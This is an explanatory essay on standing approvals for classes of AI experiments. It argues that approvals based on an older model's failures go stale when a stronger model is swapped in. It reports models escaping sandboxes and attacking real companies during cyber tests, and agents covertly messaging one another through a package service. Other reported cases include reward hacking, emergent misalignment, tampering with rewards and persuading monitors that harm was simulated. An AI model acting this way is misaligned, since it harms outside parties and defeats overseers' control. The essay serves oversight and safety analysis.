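# Keeping pre-approved classes of AI experiments safe as models grow more capable

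## Standing approvals for classes of machine learning experiments

A standing approval is permission to run any experiment of a certain kind without a separate review each time. Organisations that do a lot of repetitive, mildly risky work tend to adopt something like it, and companies that build large AI models do a great deal of such work. But these companies keep replacing the models they experiment on with more capable ones, so a standing approval that made sense for last year's model can be wrong for this year's.

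### What developers run, and how much of it

An experiment at an AI developer is usually one of four types. A training run adjusts a model's internal numbers (its weights) using a large body of data or tasks. A fine-tune does the same on a smaller scale to teach a finished model a particular skill or habit. An evaluation scores the model on a set of problems without changing its weights. An agent test gives the model tools, such as a command line or a browser, and lets it take many steps toward a goal while software logs what it does.

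The categories overlap. Reinforcement learning is a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and an automatic scorer rewards the good attempts, so one run on programming tasks contains a huge number of small agent tests. Each task, with its tools and scorer, is called an environment.

Thousands of researchers build, modify and test such environments. This figure is second-hand and only indicates an order of magnitude. It comes from InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report on a September X post by an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI. If, to take hypothetical numbers, 2,000 researchers each changed one environment a week and each change took an hour to review, the company would need fifty full-time reviewers. Most of the reviews would also be dull, since programming exercises are much alike,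 and bored reviewers approve changes without checking them properly.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an automated system that reviewed all training environments before and during runs and passed suspicious ones to a human. By the spring of 2026, its teams were producing environments faster than the system could vet them. Configuration errors accumulated, as did cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the process. Human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

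OpenAI tried something close to case-by-case review that summer. After its agents broke into another company's systems, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It then "worked through each workload individually" to decide what could safely resume, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, several weeks later, a significant number of workloads were still waiting, partly because many had to move to newly hardened systems first. OpenAI reports great cost and delays to its frontier research, even though this was a one-off review of existing work. Reviewing every new experiment this way indefinitely seems impractical.

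### An invented approval record

An experiment class is a group of experiments similar enough in task, tools, data and access that one judgement can cover them all. A standing approval lets researchers run any experiment in the class.

People or software can still check individual runs under a standing approval. Anthropic, for example, asks outside organisations that test its models on hacking tasks to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed off as intended. Software can repeat that check thousands of times. The standing approval means that people don't have to decide each time whether this kind of experiment is acceptable.

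The record below is invented. It covers a plausible class of experiments in which an agent solves security puzzles inside an isolated container, a walled-off software environment on a company's own computers.

| Field | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Task | Find the planted flaw in a small program and recover a hidden string |
| Tools | Command line, code interpreter, debugger |
| Network access | None, either to the internet or to internal systems |
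| Safeguards switched off | Refusal training reduced; misuse classifier off |
| Number of runs | Up to 5,000 a month |
| Model tested | Model A, checkpoint of 3 March |
| Evidence | 11 of 40 puzzles solved; 200 supervised attempts to leave the container, all failed |
| Owner | Head of the security evaluation team |
| Expiry | 31 December |

The fourth line follows ordinary practice, though it may look reckless. Safeguards are all the protections around a model, including monitoring, training to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers (smaller programs that screen inputs and outputs). A model that refused every question about hacking would score near zero on the puzzles, and the testers would learn nothing about its ability. Anthropic therefore gives its security evaluators models with reduced safeguards. It also warns that these tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles,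 and that testers run them many thousands of times. The class therefore combines a model that is less restricted than usual with a task that rewards finding weaknesses.

What keeps that tolerable is containment, the technical barriers that stop an experiment from affecting systems outside it.

Suppose the company finishes Model B in June and the team loads it into the container. Only the model changes, while the puzzles, tools, lack of a network connection, reduced safeguards, cap on runs, owner and expiry date all stay the same. The evidence line is also unchanged, and it still accurately describes what happened in March. Someone skimming the record for changes would find one field to update and might well see the update as clerical.

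The 200 failed escape attempts are evidence about Model A in that container. The container may be secure, or Model A may have been bad at escaping, and the record doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI acknowledged a similar dependence in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), a policy on severe risks, when it wrote that "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy. Confidence based on one model's limitations does not transfer to its successor.

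A few more terms describe what can happen to an approval after someone signs it. The expiry line is a sunset clause, which ends the approval on that date unless somebody renews it. A trigger is an event or measurement, such as the arrival of Model B, that obliges the company to review the class again. Re-validation is that review, and it checks whether the class is still low-risk with the model now in use. Suspension stops work under the approval while people examine it. Revocation ends the approval for good, and the team has to apply for a new one. A model limit names the most capable model that the approval covers. The invented record has no model limit, and its "model tested" line only records what the team did in March, so nothing in the record prevents anyone from swapping in Model B.

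### Which model, and how well anyone knows it

The base model is the trained model on which an experiment runs or from which it starts. (Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for a model fresh from its first round of training. For approvals the wider sense is the useful one, because people experiment on finished models too.)

A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during training. Two checkpoints of the same model share a name but can behave differently. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking while training its model Mythos Preview. For example, the model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer. The company discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behavior appeared. Because a model can pick up unwanted behavior within three days, the invented record gives a date as well as a name.

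A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do. Elicitation is the work of bringing out that full ability with prompts, tools, extra training and computing time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for testing with the most powerful settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that wrap a model in tools and instructions. Even then, OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may be able to do. The invented result of "11 of 40" is also a lower bound, obtained with the prompts and tools the team had in March.

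The second line is the risk staff who set and check the rules but do not run the experiments. The term comes from banking, where the traders and lenders are the first line. The owner in the invented record heads a team of testers, so they belong to the first line and have an interest in the tests going ahead. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results of capability evaluations and recommends how to respond, is only a rough counterpart to a second line, because OpenAI describes it as a cross-functional group of company leaders, which could include people who also direct research.

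### What developers have made public

As of late November 2026, no AI developer appears to have published a list of experiment classes that its staff may run without separate review, or an approval record like the invented one above. Developers may have decent reasons for this, since an attacker could learn from such a list which experiments run with safeguards off. Outsiders therefore have to infer how pre-approval works from documents written for other purposes.

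The formal policies are of limited help. The table of contents of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has headings for tiers of risk (cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, loss of control), security, reporting on models and who is responsible for what, but none for kinds of experiment.

The nearest thing to a public standing approval is a footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It covers models that OpenAI fine-tunes, distils (trains to imitate a larger model) or quantizes (stores at lower numerical precision) from a parent that it has already judged to be below its "High" capability threshold, the level at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. OpenAI states that these models will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

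The footnote has most of the parts of a standing approval: a class of work, a condition on the model it starts from, and a trigger for another review. It lacks an owner and an end date. It also belongs to a passage on which deployments the framework covers, so applying it to research stretches its meaning. And it gives no rule for descendants of a model above the threshold, which by the summer of 2026 included the most important ones. In August OpenAI concluded that Astra, then its upcoming model, might have reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity, the level above High.

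OpenAI's response to that finding is more informative than the policy. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its strengthened security controls. The work had not changed; the model had. In its post of 18 August OpenAI then set out rules that sort research workloads by type of work and by model together:

- The strictest security applies to any workload that involves Astra or a specialised cyber model, and to all other cyber-related workloads.
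- Monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for models as capable as Sol (an earlier OpenAI model) or more so.
- For Astra, monitoring covers every use with tools, whether or not it is part of training or an evaluation.

These are effectively classes, although OpenAI does not call them that, and the definition of all three includes the model. They set out what a workload must have but not who may start one. OpenAI does not explain there whether a researcher whose job meets the requirements can start it without asking first, as a standing approval would allow.

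Anthropic certifies its training environments, and a certificate that admits an environment to run after run works like a standing approval for a very small class. During the April freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and let them back in only after someone had fixed them. After the freeze, every environment had to conform to a common specification, and each one that its owner had repaired needed a new certificate before it could enter another training run. Anthropic does not disclose whether a certificate lapses when a new base model arrives. The faults it lists are reward hacks, broken tasks and misconfigurations, which are mostly defects in the environment. The published account of certification does not address changes in what the model can do, though the automated review during runs may catch some of them.

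Meanwhile, OpenAI has moved its largest pieces of work toward individual review. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could pass from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also decided to train frontier models with no live internet access, which in effect fills in the "network access" line for a whole category of work at once. These measures don't cover ordinary experiments. OpenAI can individually review a few big runs and two transitions per model, but not the thousands of smaller jobs inside the research stage, which presumably go ahead under some general permission, written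 or not.

Outsiders may soon learn more about any experiments OpenAI pre-approves. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four independent assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), who will get access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems as each assessment requires. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September. Apollo plans one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI keeps a list of pre-approved experiments, the second report is more likely to mention it, but the announced plan doesn't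 commit anyone to describing one.

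## How a stronger model makes an approved experiment class dangerous

If the invented company loads Model B into its security-puzzle class, the class can stop being low-risk in five ways. Model B may be able to do harm that Model A could not have done even if it tried. It may get out of a container that held Model A. Its runs may last longer, grow in number or affect one another. Training that left Model A well behaved may make Model B behave badly. The code, data and weights that the experiments leave behind may themselves become hazardous.

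### Approvals that rest on inability

The simplest reason to approve an experiment is that the model is too weak to do damage. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument, meaning that the system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. The paper compares this to leaving a diamond unguarded because the robber is still an infant.

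To argue that a model can't cause a particular harm, a red team (people who play the attacker) first lists ways in which the system, or someone using it, could cause it. Trying these for real would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are safer but which any model capable of the real thing should also manage. If the worry is that a model might steal another model's weights, a proxy task might be to spot weaknesses in a login system. The developer then fine-tunes the model on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks and checks that it still fails. Fine-tuning is a strong way to draw out a model's abilities, and it may also expose an advanced model that fails on purpose. The developer must also argue that the model will stay incapable for as long as the permission lasts, and that the red team is about as inventive as a real attacker.

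Clymer and colleagues were writing about decisions to deploy a system, including inside the company that built it, but their argument also applies to experiment classes. The invented company could reuse its list of attacks and perhaps its proxy tasks for Model B, but not the finding that the earlier model fails them.

That finding can go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests frontier models with capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden string. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, no model could complete expert-level challenges before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. If a team had approved a class in March 2025 because no model could do expert-level hacking, its reason would have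 been correct then but false by the following spring.

Developers can get some protection by showing that a model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task, but this margin of safety shrinks as models improve. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a fourfold margin lasts about nine months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later performed well above the trend.

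Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as potentially strong evidence but "weak" on scalability, because a system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities. Developers are trying to build such systems, so any approval that rests on inability alone will hold only for a limited time.

### The same container, a stronger model

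Other approvals rely on restrictions around the model because it might do harm without them. Clymer and colleagues call this a control argument.

A stronger model can weaken containment even if the company's computers stay the same. A control argument has to establish that the model can't get past the restrictions, which is partly a claim about the model's abilities. Developers support that claim with red teams, proxy tasks and fine-tuning. In 2024 Clymer and colleagues thought control arguments could be very strong for the models of the day, because GPT-4 seemed far from being able to copy its own weights out of a company's systems.

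A container with one obscure flaw will hold every model that can't find the flaw. If Model A tries to escape 200 times and fails, the container may still have such a flaw. Model B, which is more capable, could then find it and escape, even if nothing about the container has changed since Model A was tested.

Anthropic treats its own sandboxes (isolated computing environments like the container) this way. Since developing Mythos Preview, it has used its own models to probe them for weaknesses. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a sealed sandbox through a previously unknown vulnerability, Anthropic moved its high-risk internal security evaluations to stronger isolation. It also searched transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no model that had broken through the sandbox boundary. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, none of which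 compromised an outside system. Weaker models seem likely to have encountered at least some of the same faults and overlooked them, though nobody knows whether they did.

A model can also get past monitoring by being convincing. Anthropic later tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. One set of monitors reads a model's written reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. These would have missed the incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. They caught an internal research model of roughly equal ability, so ability alone doesn't explain the miss. Still, a monitor's record with Model A is a poor guide to what it will catch with a model that argues better.

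### Why danger can appear suddenly

The trouble a model causes often won't increase gradually as models get stronger, so nobody may notice a warning before a serious escape or attack. Such an escape or attack involves many steps, and the model has to get through all of them.

A model that succeeds at each step of a 32-step chain with probability *p* completes the chain with probability *p* to the power 32, if the steps are independent. The expected number of incidents is the number of runs times the chance per run. The last column below uses the invented record's cap of 5,000 runs a month and assumes, pessimistically, that every run attempts the chain.

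| Success at each step | Success at all 32 steps | Expected completions in 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 2 in 10 billion | 0.000001 |
| 70% | About 1 in 90,000 | 0.06 |
| 80% | About 1 in 1,300 | 4 |
| 90% | 3% | 170 |
| 97% | 38% | 1,900 |

A model whose success rate per step rises from 50% to 70% has become much more capable, but the company sees no sign of it because it should expect only about one incident every eighteen months. A further rise to 80% increases the expected rate to four incidents a month. Two hundred supervised attempts would most likely miss the change, because even at 80% per step they would probably all fail.

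The steps of a real attack are not independent or equally hard. A model that can carry out one kind of login attack can probably carry out the next, while one that lacks a particular skill will get stuck at the same step every time. AISI's test range "The Last Ones" gives some idea of what happens in practice. It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours.

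In April AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. In May AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

The simple formula fits these results badly. If a run ends at the first failed step, a model that averages 16 steps should have a success rate of about 95% per step and finish roughly one run in five. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten. That could be chance, but more likely a few steps are much harder than the rest and stop most of the weaker model's attempts. The danger can still appear suddenly, because if one step blocks every run, the finishing rate stays at zero until a model learns that step, and then jumps. The average number of steps completed would be a better warning sign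 than the number of finished runs, though it wouldn't show how close the model was to getting past the hard step.

The improvement in May came from a newer checkpoint with the same model name. The difference between 3 and 6 out of 10 could partly be luck, but the newer checkpoint also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before. An approval record that lists only "Mythos Preview" would not show that the checkpoint had changed.

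These results are good evidence that models can now sustain long chains of hacking steps, but weaker evidence about whether they can get past any particular barrier. AISI told the models to attack and gave them a foothold in the network, and its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A monitored container at an AI developer ought to be a harder target, and the figures don't measure how often models would escape from one.

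### Longer runs, more runs and runs that interact

The calculation above gives the model one try at each step, but real agents can usually try again. Suppose the model succeeds at a step half the time, a failed attempt does no lasting damage, and attempts are independent. Giving the same model time for five attempts per step raises its success rate per step from 50% to 97%, and its chance of completing all 32 steps from about 2 in 10 billion to 36%.

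This is why an approval should specify the length of a run, which the invented record omits. AISI measures length in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. On its ranges, models kept making progress as their budgets grew to the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. On a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. With the cap removed, it solved the sixth on every attempt too. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. A generous limit that made little difference to Model A could therefore help Model B a great deal.

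Researchers also have more reason to run stronger models for longer, since a weak model would make little progress even in a day. In the incidents at Anthropic's outside evaluator, each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the people who approved such a test had expected an hour of puzzle solving, they would have assessed a different experiment from the one that ran.

As agents become useful, people start more of them, and the expected number of incidents rises in proportion to the number of runs. Going from 5,000 runs a month to 50,000 has the same effect as a tenfold rise in the chance of an incident per run, but it looks like routine growth. Anthropic says that by early April its internal use of autonomous agents had outgrown its traditional methods of access control and monitoring.

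Interaction between runs can matter even more. Consider again the 32-step chain, with a 50% chance of success at each step and one try per step in each run. If every run starts from scratch, about one in 4.3 billion would complete the chain. If the runs share a folder and each can pick up where the last one failed, the chain would be complete after 33 runs on average. This case is idealised, because some failures would wipe out earlier progress or attract attention, but it shows how much a shared folder could help an attacker.

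Clymer and colleagues propose that developers assess a large system in two stages, first asking what each part could do alone and then what the parts could do together. Evidence from single supervised runs covers only the first stage. The record's "no network access" line helps with the second, but it doesn't rule out a shared disk, a shared store of software packages, or a scorer that passes text from one run to another. Teams set these up for convenience, and they are harmless if the model doesn't use them.

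### The same training on a different model

Some experiment classes train a model instead of testing it. A new base model can make such a class dangerous by responding differently to the training.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that had a security hole but didn't warn about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested to a user with marital trouble that hiring a hitman could be a fresh start. About 20% of its answers to a set of eight questions were misaligned, compared with none before the fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

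Fine-tuning on insecure code had almost no effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, which are weaker models, but after the same training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 50% of the time. A developer that approved "fine-tune on insecure code" after testing GPT-4o-mini would have badly underestimated its effect on GPT-4.1.

A short description of the data would not have helped much either. The same code did not produce similar misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. An approval record that describes the dataset as "6,000 samples of vulnerable code" fits both versions of the dataset.

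The effect may not grow with capability as clearly as those first results suggest. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 openly available models twice with different random seeds. Only two of the 12 showed the effect both times, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, larger models tended to show more misalignment (correlation 0.67), but that correlation comes mostly from the few largest.

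Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation between a model's size and how much its bad behaviour increased after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on prompts outside the training subject. Their measure is the rise in the rate of bad behaviour divided by the largest possible rise, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

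The three studies use different scales, so the table allows comparison only within a study.

| Study and measure | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues: misaligned answers to eight questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini | Nearly none |
| | GPT-4o | About 20% |
| | GPT-4.1 | About 50% |
| Schreiber and Goldstein: points lost on a ten-point alignment scale, relative to training on secure code | DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) | 3.7 |
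| | GPT-4o (size undisclosed) | 2.4 |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 1.5, significant in one run of two |
| | Qwen3-235B | 1.1 |
| | Seven open models of 4 to 120 billion | No significant effect |
| Domingues and colleagues: share of the largest possible worsening, over 13 datasets | Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
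| | Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| | Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The results probably differ partly because the teams used different models and data. The largest model Domingues and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters, so they could not have seen a jump above 200 billion. They also mostly used datasets other than insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models they tested became misaligned, including the small ones, although larger models still did worse.

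The evidence on model size is mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, Domingues and colleagues found a slightly weaker effect in the 32-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion one, while an earlier study cited by Schreiber and Goldstein found a much stronger effect in the larger model after training on bad medical advice.

Size is also only a rough measure of capability. The two newest models in the Domingues study had the lowest scores, which is some evidence against better models being more susceptible. But Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero score may be an artifact of the fine-tuning method, which adjusts only some of a model's parts and misses more of them in that design. At the high end of the scores, Ministral-3-14B lost almost seven points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be a general loss of ability. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training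 run, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how much a second run can differ.

The measured rate also depends on the choice of questions. GPT-4o's 20% comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because the answers were interesting. On a broader set of 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

The effect doesn't reliably grow with capability, though the size of the largest models does look like a risk factor. Approvals can still fail because nobody can predict a recipe's effect on a new model from its effect on the old one, and all three studies support that.

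Early stopping, the usual remedy, has the same weakness. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models often learn the intended task before they become misaligned, so a developer can stop training early and keep most of the benefit. In their 40-step training runs, the last safe step was 8 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 36 for the version without chat training. An approval that fixed the recipe at 30 steps would be safe for the version without chat training but far too long for DeepSeek-V3.1. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping is dependable at all, based on their own runs with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

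### Anthropic's 80 flawed training environments

Flawed reinforcement learning environments are more of a worry than insecure-code training. Some flawed environments get past review, but an AI developer is unlikely to approve insecure-code training by accident.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which it deliberately trained a model from its large Opus class on 80 real but flawed environments. Models had reward hacked in some of these environments during actual training runs, and a quality review had found that they could have done so in the others. Anthropic then tested the trained model in simulated security incidents, using another language model to simulate every computer system the agent touched.

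The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to the company and to outsiders. In other tests it tampered with its own reward function, tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making bioweapons, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved better in the security simulations.

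This is strong evidence that cheating in training can cause serious misbehaviour elsewhere, at least in simulation. Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI followed up an earlier Anthropic study of this kind by looking for the effect outside a production training system. They found it to some extent, as the title of their paper indicates: *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

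The experiment does not show that a stronger base model makes the same flaws more dangerous, because Anthropic changed the training data and kept the starting model fixed. The public models in the comparison differ from the trained one in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of a stronger base model. That would require training a weak model and a strong one on the same 80 environments and comparing how much each changed, which Anthropic does not report doing.

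A stronger model should find loopholes that a weaker one missed, so training in an environment that passed review last year would teach it to cheat. This is an inference. Anthropic also says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, though that is only one developer's experience.

### Outputs that become hazardous

Even a perfectly contained run can leave a company with dangerous outputs. The invented record doesn't mention outputs, which was reasonable for Model A because its logs contain solutions to puzzles whose flaws the testers planted. Model B might solve a puzzle by using a real, previously unknown flaw in the debugger or the container software. The log would then contain working instructions for attacking every company that uses the same software, and it would be stored in the same folder as before, open to the same people.

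A reviewer who inspects stored training data by eye can't be sure that it is harmless. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o continue sequences of numbers under an instruction to be "evil and misaligned", then removed the instruction and kept the numbers. The dataset had nearly 15,000 sequences, and numbers with ugly associations, such as 666, appeared often. After fine-tuning on it, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, especially to questions in a format like that of the training data. Numbers generated without the instruction had almost no effect. The hazard in this case came from the instruction and didn't require a more capable model.

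A second experiment, in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. The models repeatedly trained on their own answers to harmful prompts, which they had produced with a fixed cue, the word "Excellent". The increase in misalignment grew steadily with size, from slightly below zero at 0.6 billion parameters to 64% and 65% on two tests of harmful compliance at 32 billion. Part of this difference arose because the smaller models complied more to begin with and had less room to get worse. The larger models also reacted more strongly to the cue, so their answers carried more of its effect into the next round. A class such as "generate answers and retrain on them" could therefore look safe when tested on a small model but cause misalignment in the full-sized one.

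Weights are the most valuable output, and they become more valuable as the model grows more capable. Anthropic decided in early April that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. An experiment that saves a copy of the model with reduced safeguards gives attackers another set of weights to steal. Such a copy is close to worthless to a thief if the model is weak, but it might be the most dangerous file the company has if the model is Mythos-class.

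### Whether stronger models also behave better

All this assumes that a more capable model is at least as inclined to cause harm as its predecessor, which may not be true. Developers put a lot of effort into making models behave well, and if that effort keeps pace with capability, Model B might stay in the container even though it could get out.

In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, has generally become rarer across Anthropic's production models, and additional alignment training reduced it further in an experiment.

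However, the trend is uneven. Mythos 5 was more prone than any other model Anthropic tested to attack systems outside the exercise or leave its sandbox, and the company's checks before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% means for real systems.

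Good behaviour can also fail to carry over when models take on a new kind of work. Anthropic, describing its earlier training methods, says that its alignment training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chat, with no tool use. That was enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models acted as agents. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent frontier models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud while working as autonomous agents. These are case studies, so they show that such failures still happen but not how often.

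A model's better starting behaviour may not survive further training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the models that started out best aligned tended to lose the most alignment when fine-tuned on insecure code, even after controlling for model size, though they caution that this could reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

A moderate improvement in ability can easily outweigh a moderate improvement in behaviour. A fall in the rate of harmful attempts from 80% to 30% cuts their number by a factor of less than three. In the 32-step table, raising the success rate per step from 70% to 80% multiplies the chance of completing an attempt by about seventy. The two figures come from quite different settings, and the second would be irrelevant for a model that never tried.

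Clymer and colleagues treat good behaviour as a separate ground for safety, which they call trustworthiness. It requires reliable tests of how the model behaves in a wide range of situations, and a reason to think it will keep behaving that way. An approval based on Model A's failure to escape includes neither. Relying on trustworthiness is especially risky in the security-puzzle class because its safeguards are reduced.

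## Cyber capability tests at AI developers, 2025 to 2026

The security-puzzle class in the invented record has real counterparts. Anthropic began testing its models' hacking ability in February 2025, when it ran Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Between 20 and 28 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that models in such tests had acted against real companies or people outside the exercise.

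OpenAI and AISI both call their tests "routine", and Anthropic runs such tests regularly before releases. None of the three describes its tests as a pre-approved class, but they presumably ran under something like a standing approval, written or not.

### How Anthropic's tests grew

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company added benchmarks as new ones came out and its models improved. By the time it tested Mythos 5, these included CyberGym and ExploitBench, which measure whether a model can find new software vulnerabilities. Outside firms built some of the test environments and helped run them, because they could offer more variety than Anthropic could alone.

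Only the model changes in the invented record, but at Anthropic the tasks and suppliers changed too, and by 2026 some runs involved more than a day of work. The safety argument was apparently still that the model could run without the classifiers and monitoring that protect released versions, because the targets were fictional and the network was sealed. Anthropic has since dropped part of that argument and now considers an advanced agent a substantial threat in itself, even in an environment with no sensitive information to steal.

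### Six runs out of 141,006

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs.

All six took place in environments from one outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

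- In four runs of one test, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
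- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before it published its account. Neither had noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't the rate at which any Claude model escapes. The total pools different models and tests, and Anthropic's July account doesn't break it down or include the number of runs that had a working connection. If, hypothetically, only 1,000 did, the rate among those would be six in a thousand, or about 140 times higher. Four of the six runs came from a single test with the same problematic name, so they are closer to one event than to four. The way to the internet was also open, so the models didn't break out of anything, and the figure can't measure how well a sealed environment would have held.

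The count was also too low. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else of similar severity. The total rose to seven runs, and the date of the earliest known incident moved from April to January. Anthropic therefore ran the class for at least six months after its first known failure before anyone noticed.

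### OpenAI's eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI's incident began in training and carried over into the company's cyber tests. The main test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package service. They came to use that service as a message board and a route to the internet.

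The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face, the company the agents attacked, hosts open-source AI models and datasets.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents in the package service |
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet; an internal team sees disallowed internet access and message-board activity |
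| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym test gain administrator access to the package service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace the activity to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | Agent traffic crashes the service; OpenAI discovers the takeover, blocks the known route and rebuilds the service |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
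| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
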